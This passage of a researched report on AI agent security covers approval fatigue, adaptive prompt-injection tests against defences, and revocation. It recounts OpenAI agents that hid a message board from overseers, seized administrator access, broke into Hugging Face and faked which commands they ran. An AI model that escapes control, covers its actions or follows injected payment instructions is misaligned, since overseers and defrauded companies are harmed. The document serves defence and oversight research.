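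Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA suits tasks poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through, because the agent's program has to start the exchange. They expect this to require further design work.

### People approve too readily

A secure route to Alice's phone does little good if she approves every request that appears there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, which closely resembles the consent fatigue NIST described. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

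In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

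Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, which may well have lowered the overall refusal rate. But this doesn't readily explain why the rate fell as the number of requests grew.

Other research found a less extreme version of the same problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40% of the requests in which an agent was exceeding its task. In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although the policy group had only 16 people. A company would probably do better to have a specialist write the payment rules than to leave them to each employee.

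*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. Requests often showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

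*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may keep approving actions because of habit, tiredness or deadlines. Software that asks less often after a run of approvals may therefore be responding to fatigue rather than trust.

One remedy is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and asking again only when the agent needs more authority. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they read plans more carefully, though some may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

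Another option is to let software handle routine requests. Anthropic's classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The approval request can also be more useful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let a person correct an action's details as well as approve or reject it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. Alice would have little basis for judging "Pay £7,200 to account 20461973?" unless she knew the supplier's account number by heart. She would be more likely to stop the payment if the notification also showed that the number differs from the one on file and came from an e-mail that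 morning.

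## Tests in which the attacker adapts

Researchers usually test a defence against prompt injection by giving an agent ordinary tasks and planting malicious text in the material it reads. AgentDojo's attacks, for example, stay the same from one study to the next. A defence can block all of them by detecting features they happen to share, but miss the same request in different words.

Fixed tests have misled researchers before. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note that many defences for image-recognition software withstood fixed attacks but failed once somebody adapted the attack to them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. However, none of these defences limited an agent's actions from outside the model.

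A fair test lets the attacker respond to the defence and states the conditions. For the invoice agent, the testers would need to specify:

- what the fraudster knows, which could be anything from nothing to the full text of the company's payment rules
- how many invoices he may send, and what he learns from each
- what counts as success, since getting an agent to open a link is much easier than getting it to pay
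- how many honest invoices the agent still pays, because an agent that pays nobody is perfectly safe

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also propose counting how often the defence asks a person for approval. Otherwise a defence could score well by passing every hard decision to that person, regardless of what they decided.

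### Ten defences against an attacker who rewrites

Ma and colleagues kept AgentDojo's tasks but added an automated attacker that can plant text in something the agent will read, such as a bill, and has six rounds to improve it. The attacker isn't told which defence it faces or exactly what the user will ask for, only how many times each version worked. A real fraudster has similarly limited information, since he can count the payments that arrive but can't see why the others failed.

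The researchers tested ten defences. Two add warnings to what the model reads, four remove suspicious text before the agent sees it, and four limit what the agent may do. These are the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, over 389 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal:

| Defence | What it does | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
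| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the model | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and warns the model | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Removes text that a classifier flags | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that a classifier flags | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes text that a classifier flags | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
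| DataFilter | Has a language model remove injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Has a language model plan and check actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard stopped the fixed injection in that bill but let the adaptive one through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. The attacker succeeded against PIGuard 26.0% of the time with just two rounds of practice, and doubling the usual six rounds to twelve raised its success rate only to 30.8%.

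Progent held up whether or not the attacker adapted, with attacks succeeding at most 8.2% of the time overall on any of the five models in the main AgentDojo tests. The adaptive rate in the table is slightly lower than the fixed rate because Ma and colleagues required their attacker to write new text each time. A real attacker could reuse the old text if it worked better, so the higher rate is the safer one to use.

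The result for Progent may also slightly overstate its resistance to attack. To save money, the researchers let the attacker practise against a version that used a different language model to write its policies, then measured the attacker's success against the standard version. They acknowledge that an attacker who practised on the standard version could do better.

The choice of agent matters at least as much as the choice of defence. GPT-4o-mini is an older model that is easy to hijack. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and the adaptive one 1.8%, so almost any defence would look good on that model. With PIGuard defending DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model, fixed attacks never succeeded, but adaptive ones succeeded 8.2% of the time.

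Vague instructions made attacks easier. The adaptive attack against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, 31% when the agent had to find details such as the amount or the payee in a document, and 54% when the agent had to rely on the document to know what to do. Alice's request to pay the week's invoices belongs in the middle group. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases across four tasks, but a second benchmark showed a similar pattern in two of its three groups of tasks.

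Even results for fixed attacks depend heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues also tested PIGuard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Fixed attacks succeeded 6% to 8% of the time, and the agent completed 71% of harmless tasks. In Ma and colleagues' test, the attack success rate was 0% and the agent completed 44% of harmless tasks. Ma and colleagues left out one group of AgentDojo's tasks and had the classifier delete individual sentences, which may explain part of the difference. Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when the defence, model and benchmark have the same names.

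A test can be called adaptive and still use a weak attacker. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated attacks the same number of tries as their own. The best of the four succeeded against DataFilter 5.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the new attack. If they had tested only the earlier attacks, DataFilter would have looked fairly strong.

### A small test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent in June 2026, with an attacker who knew how the defence worked. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. Averaged over three runs, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time.

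An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably weak. The researchers wrote a single template by hand, and they suspect that their changes made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try attacks that use only actions Progent already allows, or automated attacks that use access to the model's internals.

The test also covered only the first eight user tasks in each of three groups. In one group, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison rests on the other 16 tasks. The three runs gave very similar results, but they all used the same tasks and template. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of tasks under attack, down from 45% without it, and made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

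The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. They say only that the result is "consistent with" the idea that rules outside the model are harder to defeat. The result also agrees with adaptive tests by Progent's designers, who reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% on GPT-4o.

### Agents that browse the web

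*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against a better-informed attacker, which knew what each defence examined and how it reached a decision, but not its internal parameters. The attacker had up to ten rounds, with feedback from the defence. The researchers built 360 malicious pages that imitate ten real websites. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake login form, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defence intervened.

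The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for those that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. This figure overstates the weakness of the defences, because most of it is due to the agent. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that fell for 89% to 92% of the fixed attack pages with no defence. Most of the defences made little difference even before the attacker adapted.

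Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. For agents that get the list of page elements as well as screenshots, the attacker's success rate rose from 15.9% against the fixed pages to 80.6% against the adapted ones. For agents that see only screenshots, it rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. DeAction, which has a language model compare each proposed action with the user's task, did poorly even against the fixed pages. The attacker's success rate rose from 70.4% to 74.1% for agents with the element list and from 60.9% to 88.3% for screenshot-only agents. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for agents with the list, but in only 5 of 60 for screenshot-only agents.

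The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, and the attacker's success rate against it fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of pages with harmless pop-ups, up from about 1%. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the original fixed pages, so the retrained detector apparently wasn't tested against an attacker who had adapted to it. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence that retraining stops adaptive attacks, and Ma and colleagues expect attackers to respond to such retraining by adapting again.

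### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. VentureBeat credits Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 with separating results by the kind of environment the agent works in, which other laboratories' cards don't do.

The differences between environments are large. The table covers older Claude models. "Safeguards" are the extra protections Anthropic runs around a model.

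| Model | Agent's work | Tries | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browsing | Up to 100 per environment, but the rate is per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's account of its browser defences, the next two from VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, and the last from its report on Opus 4.8. The attacker may have improved between the two coding tests, so the figures don't show that the newer model is weaker.

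In Anthropic's browser results, 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so an attacker with 100 tries could have a much higher chance of getting through. Anthropic used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure, so 1.4% would be between 31 and 45 successes. Those successes might all come from a few badly protected environments or be spread across many.

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports better results. Anthropic says the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm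 Gray Swan devised the benchmark, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, in which its own model did best.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios for browser agents. That is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The scenarios aren't a random sample, and future attackers may use methods they don't cover.

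### A small chance, many times over

A low success rate is less comforting when tries are cheap. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each e-mail has a 1% chance of fooling its target, a fraudster who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A defence that cuts the chance per e-mail to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but he can get back to 63% by sending 1,000. He can also spread the e-mails over many companies if he doesn't mind which one pays.

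The laboratories' figures show that real tries aren't independent. The next table compares the published success rate for several tries with the rate that the single-try figure would predict if tries were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from the reports on the later models.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Reported |
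|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every reported rate is lower than the prediction. The most likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks have a 2% chance per try in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios. Near-copies of a failed message may also fail for the same reason it did, so trying more of them adds little to the attacker's chances.

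An attacker who learns from each failure can become more likely to succeed with each attempt, in which case the simple formula underestimates his overall chance of success. A company can lower that chance by noticing the failed attempts and blocking the sender, but these tests don't measure that effect.

An attack that works against one company may also work against others. Zhang and colleagues tested the pages they had adapted to one model, unchanged, on agents built on two other models. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. If a thousand companies rent the same invoice agent, a forged invoice that works on one may work on most of them. An attacker can also practise on his own copy of the agent, where no victim sees the failures.

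### Whether rules on actions hold better

AutoDojo supports the expectation that fixed rules on actions, such as the rule about accounts on file, resist an adaptive attacker better than text classifiers do.

How well monitoring an agent's actions protects against attacks depends partly on what judges those actions. DRIFT and DeAction both use a language model as the judge. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, though only to 6.4%, and they usually got past DeAction. Progent's weak point may be the language model that writes its policies. When the content of an outside document determined what the agent should do, the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in 5 of 24 cases with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

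The tests also make rules on actions look more effective than they would be against some real attacks. AutoDojo counts an attack as successful if it makes the agent perform a particular action, which is what these rules restrict. Wang and colleagues point out that rules about the flow of data can miss an attack that leaves the flow unchanged, such as a phishing advertisement added to an e-mail that goes to the right person. Narisetty and colleagues propose next testing attacks that stay within an agent's permitted actions. For the invoice agent, such an attack might be an inflated payment to a real supplier's account.

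Some rules are safe partly because they stop the agent from doing its work. On GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 26% of harmless tasks, down from 67%. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents completed 2% to 7% of harmless tasks with Progent, compared with 37% to 47% without it. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for its tasks. CaMeL's own designers wrote the policies it used in the AgentDojo tests. A company would have to write its own, and probably wouldn't do it as well.

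ROPE may offer a better compromise, since it kept the attack success rate below 7% on AgentDojo with a smaller loss of usefulness. But ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The pattern is tentative because it rests mainly on one benchmark study that ran each test once and limited the attacker to six rounds. For payments, though, a company doesn't need to know whether the pattern holds, because it can use both a rule about accounts on file and a classifier.

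### Whole systems

All these tests concern prompt injection, and most examine one defence at a time. A company would normally run several, such as a classifier, an action check and a person who approves large payments. Two defences that each let through 10% of attacks will together let through 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if the same attacks fool both. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for attacks that fool both, so testing the defences separately can't show how well the combination works.

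None of these studies tests attacks on a complete commercial system for managing agents, with its identity service, gateway, detectors and human reviewers all working as a customer would use them. Microsoft's Guardian Agents and SecureAuth's platform are among the systems they leave out. Anthropic's browser tests come closest to testing a whole product, because they include the safeguards customers get, but Anthropic ran them on its own product and decided what to publish.

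The tests also don't cover token thieves or abusive customers, who may work over several weeks or through several accounts. Testing a defence against either would take much longer than six rounds with a benchmark, and would need realistic records of honest activity, which companies have good reasons not to share. Alice's company could run a modest version by hiring testers to pose as a supplier, giving them a month and a dummy bank account, and counting both the payments they obtain and the honest invoices that go unpaid.

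## Cutting off an agent, and how long it takes

Some attacks will get past the classifiers, rules and reviewers, so a company also needs a way to stop an agent that is doing harm. If someone at Alice's company notices that the invoice agent is paying a fraudster, the company can let the agent's credentials expire, revoke them, warn the bank, or halt the program.

### Four ways to stop the invoice agent

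The simplest way to cut off an agent is to stop renewing its credentials and wait for them to expire. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The company doesn't have to contact the bank, which will refuse the token once it expires, but the agent can keep making payments until then.

The company can instead revoke the token at its authorisation server. How soon this takes effect depends on how the bank checks tokens. If the bank asks the server about the token on every request, it will refuse the agent's next one. If it checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it won't learn of the revocation and will accept the token until it expires. A bank that asks the server but stores the answer for ten minutes could keep accepting a revoked token for up to ten minutes.

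A warning to the bank can close that gap. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one company subscribe to security events from another, which arrive as signed messages. Two profiles define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as its revocation. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers the security of accounts, for example when somebody has disabled one. For the invoice agent, it might work like this:

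1. The bank subscribes to events from Alice's company.
2. The company detects the fraud and sends an event saying that it has revoked the agent's session.
3. The bank checks the signature and finds the sessions and stored tokens that belong to the agent.
4. The bank ends those sessions, discards the tokens and refuses further orders.

A recipient doesn't always have to cut the agent off completely. Kasselman and colleagues also suggest reducing its privileges, making it get a new token with tighter limits, or rerunning the access rules. They require recipients to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" but set no specific time limit. Subscribing is optional, and the bank may collect events at intervals instead of receiving them at once, which adds to the delay.

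The event has to identify the agent separately from Alice. If the agent logs in with her password, the bank may end her session when it ends the agent's, and may then let the agent log straight back in.

Halting the program stops the agent, including anything it does without a credential. But the company has to know where every copy is running, and halting them doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token to another machine from using it.

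| Method | What it depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Let credentials expire | An issuer that refuses to renew them | The agent, until expiry; anyone with a static key |
| Revoke the token | Services that ask the authorisation server | Access to services that check tokens themselves |
| Send a signal | Services that subscribe and act on it | Access to services outside the arrangement |
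| Halt the program | Control of every machine where it runs | Thieves with copied tokens, sub-agents elsewhere, payments already scheduled |

A company can use all four at once, and probably should. If the signal never reaches the bank, the token will still expire.

### The sub-agent that keeps working

If the bank now refuses the invoice agent's token, the payment sub-agent can keep paying the fraudster, because its own token has no lasting link to the invoice agent's.

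Other things besides tokens can outlast a revocation. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent may continue after the agent above it changes its plan, and that stored data may remain available after an agent loses access to the source. A queued message may also be sent after somebody withdraws approval for it.

The company could cancel everything below the invoice agent, but this causes trouble if agents share sub-agents. Say the payment agent also pays staff expenses for Bob in the finance department:

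- Alice → invoice agent → payment agent
- Bob → expenses agent → payment agent

Shutting down the payment agent would stop the fraud but also leave Bob's colleagues without their expenses. VERA, a research design that Zhou and Zhang summarise, treats each arrow as a separate permission that somebody can withdraw. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority to it remains. Put formally, if E is the set of delegations and R the set that people have revoked, an agent keeps its access when

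E ∖ R contains a path from a person to that agent

When Alice withdraws her delegation, no path leads to the invoice agent any more, so it loses its access. The payment agent is still connected to Bob and can continue his work.

Tracing every path back to a person avoids two mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent sends some orders through a currency agent, which passes them to the payment agent. A system that only counted the arrows pointing at the payment agent would still find one from the currency agent, although the authority behind it came from Alice. In such a system, two agents that had delegated to each other could also keep each other authorised indefinitely.

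Keeping the payment agent running for Bob is also risky, because Alice's fraudulent order may still be in its queue. If the agent holds one broad permission for both people, it could carry out that order with Bob's authority, which would be another confused deputy problem. Each order therefore needs to stay linked to the person who authorised it.

Zhou and Zhang note that such designs depend on clear revocation rules and on coordinating the graph's state between systems. A bank outside the company can't consult the graph. The company can use the graph to identify which permissions should end, but it still needs expiry, a token check or a signal to end them at the bank.

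### Two actions a second

Suppose a hijacked agent takes r actions a second, the company notices after D seconds, and cutting the agent off takes another C seconds. The number of harmful actions is

r × (D + C)

At two actions a second, an agent whose misuse goes unnoticed for 5 minutes has taken 600 actions. The table adds to these the actions the agent takes while the company cuts it off. For tokens, the table assumes that the company refuses any renewal as soon as it notices the misuse and that the current token is halfway through its life. The last row assumes a static key that somebody replaces the next day.

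| How access ends | Time to cut off | Total if noticed after 5 minutes | Total if noticed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token expires | 30 minutes | 4,200 | 1,213,200 |
| A 5-minute token expires | 2.5 minutes | 900 | 1,209,900 |
| A revocation signal arrives | 10 seconds | 620 | 1,209,620 |
| Somebody replaces a static key | 24 hours | 173,400 | 1,382,400 |

If a company detects misuse in 5 minutes, the shorter token prevents 3,300 actions, more than three-quarters of the total. If detection takes a week, the shorter token prevents the same 3,300 out of about 1.2 million. The token's lifetime hardly matters then, because the agent keeps renewing its token until somebody notices. Such a company would prevent far more actions by halving its detection time than by any improvement in revocation.

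In the Salesloft Drift theft, 12 days passed between the earliest known use of the stolen tokens and the notice that led customers to invalidate them, so a week isn't an extreme assumption.

Even fast revocation can come too late to prevent a loss. Under the payment rules described earlier, with limits of £5,000 per payment and £20,000 a day, an agent making two £5,000 payments a second reaches the daily limit in two seconds. A 10-second revocation signal wouldn't save any of that day's £20,000, but the daily limit would hold the loss from a week of undetected fraud to £140,000. A company depends more on limits that apply before detection when its detection is slow.

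### From May to July at OpenAI

METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large AI companies' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The cases include escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users didn't want. The attack on Hugging Face has an unusually detailed timeline because both companies and a group of outside investigators published accounts. The timeline includes several attempts to cut agents off.

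The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and they misused it first to exchange messages and later to get onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give these dates:

| What the agents did | When | Who noticed first | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in the package store during training | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | By 26 August |
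| Took administrator control of the package store | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring flagged related activity on 27 June; staff found the takeover on 5 July | By 26 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July, after attempts from 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring, on 19 July | By 26 August |

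The dates in the last column are a poor guide to how quickly anyone detected the activity. The events of May and June became public two to three months later, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of the first within about two weeks and of the second within a day. More time passed between noticing the activity and acting on it. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.

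The agents continued for another week, until their activity brought the store down late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI took the damaged store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It also stopped giving new evaluations the shared credential that the agents had misused. The leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

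Revocation made the old credentials useless, but it did not keep agents off the internet. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. They rebuilt the message board that afternoon. OpenAI had removed one set of permissions, but the agents it restarted were just as inclined to look for others. Some ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board and unintended internet access.

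### Who connected the two investigations

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used language models to sort through security alerts, and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's later explanation that it had to connect thousands of weak signals because the agents' few successes were hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

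At that point Hugging Face knew the attacker was an automated system but not which model powered it or who ran it. The agents had used real Hugging Face users' credentials, so the access records didn't contain OpenAI's name. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI examined files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same event. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account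 in its records.

It took both companies' records to match the misbehaving agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew which agents were misbehaving but not whom they had attacked, and Hugging Face didn't know which agents had attacked it. The match might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't kept track of the credentials it replaced.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used and compared them with its platform's logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds, much slower than the hypothetical agent in the timing example, although some actions may be missing from the timeline.

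Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. This unexpectedly delayed the investigation. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what usually takes days, and recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before they need it.

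Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, used different evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully made it look as if it had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale, but it confirms that an agent's own record can't be the only evidence of what the agent did.

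The investigators' account has limits too. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Ten days to the last known copy

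OpenAI's second attempt to stop the agents went much further than revoking credentials. Soon after looking into the alert of 19 July, it stopped the evaluation runs in progress. Early on 20 July it shut down six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 parts of the package store they were using for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Later that day it blocked the evaluation from running anywhere in the company.

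Halting the original agents wouldn't have ended the access they had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate evaluation found a secret signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking individual credentials doesn't stop someone who has the signing key, because they can make new ones at any time. The defender has to replace the key and invalidate everything signed with it.

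Finding every copy of the model took longer still:

- By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the model's family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the corresponding parameters.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
- On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model in the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

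OpenAI halted the dangerous evaluation at the start, but it didn't shut down the last running copy, a leftover checkpoint, until ten days after the alert. Nothing suggests that the checkpoint did any harm, though OpenAI had overlooked it despite controlling its own machines. Most companies don't have a complete register of their agents, so they may have more trouble. Anthropic also took about ten days to ban the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

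Constellation Research argues that a kill switch is of little use to a company that can't see when it needs one. In OpenAI's case in June, however, staff had seen the activity but hadn't judged it serious enough to stop.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend. The company says it improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

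OpenAI tightened its isolation of risky evaluations. It also began requiring monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It had already been using such monitors elsewhere, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI also set out to define more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

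The most specific change is to set target times for human responses. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

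Half an hour is reasonable for a person who has to read a long transcript, but in the timing example it would allow 3,600 more actions. Even with detection in 5 minutes and a 10-second signal, the total would be 4,220, slightly more than with the 60-minute token and an immediate decision. OpenAI is working on tools that halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task, and on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate work without human review, which does less harm in an evaluation than in a payments department.

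OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In an evaluation it created after the incident, models were up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this attack, and future agents may behave differently. An alert a day earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The monitors also depend on models' reasoning staying readable.

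Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned changes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. That access would also let them check whether the new alerts lead anyone to stop an agent in time.
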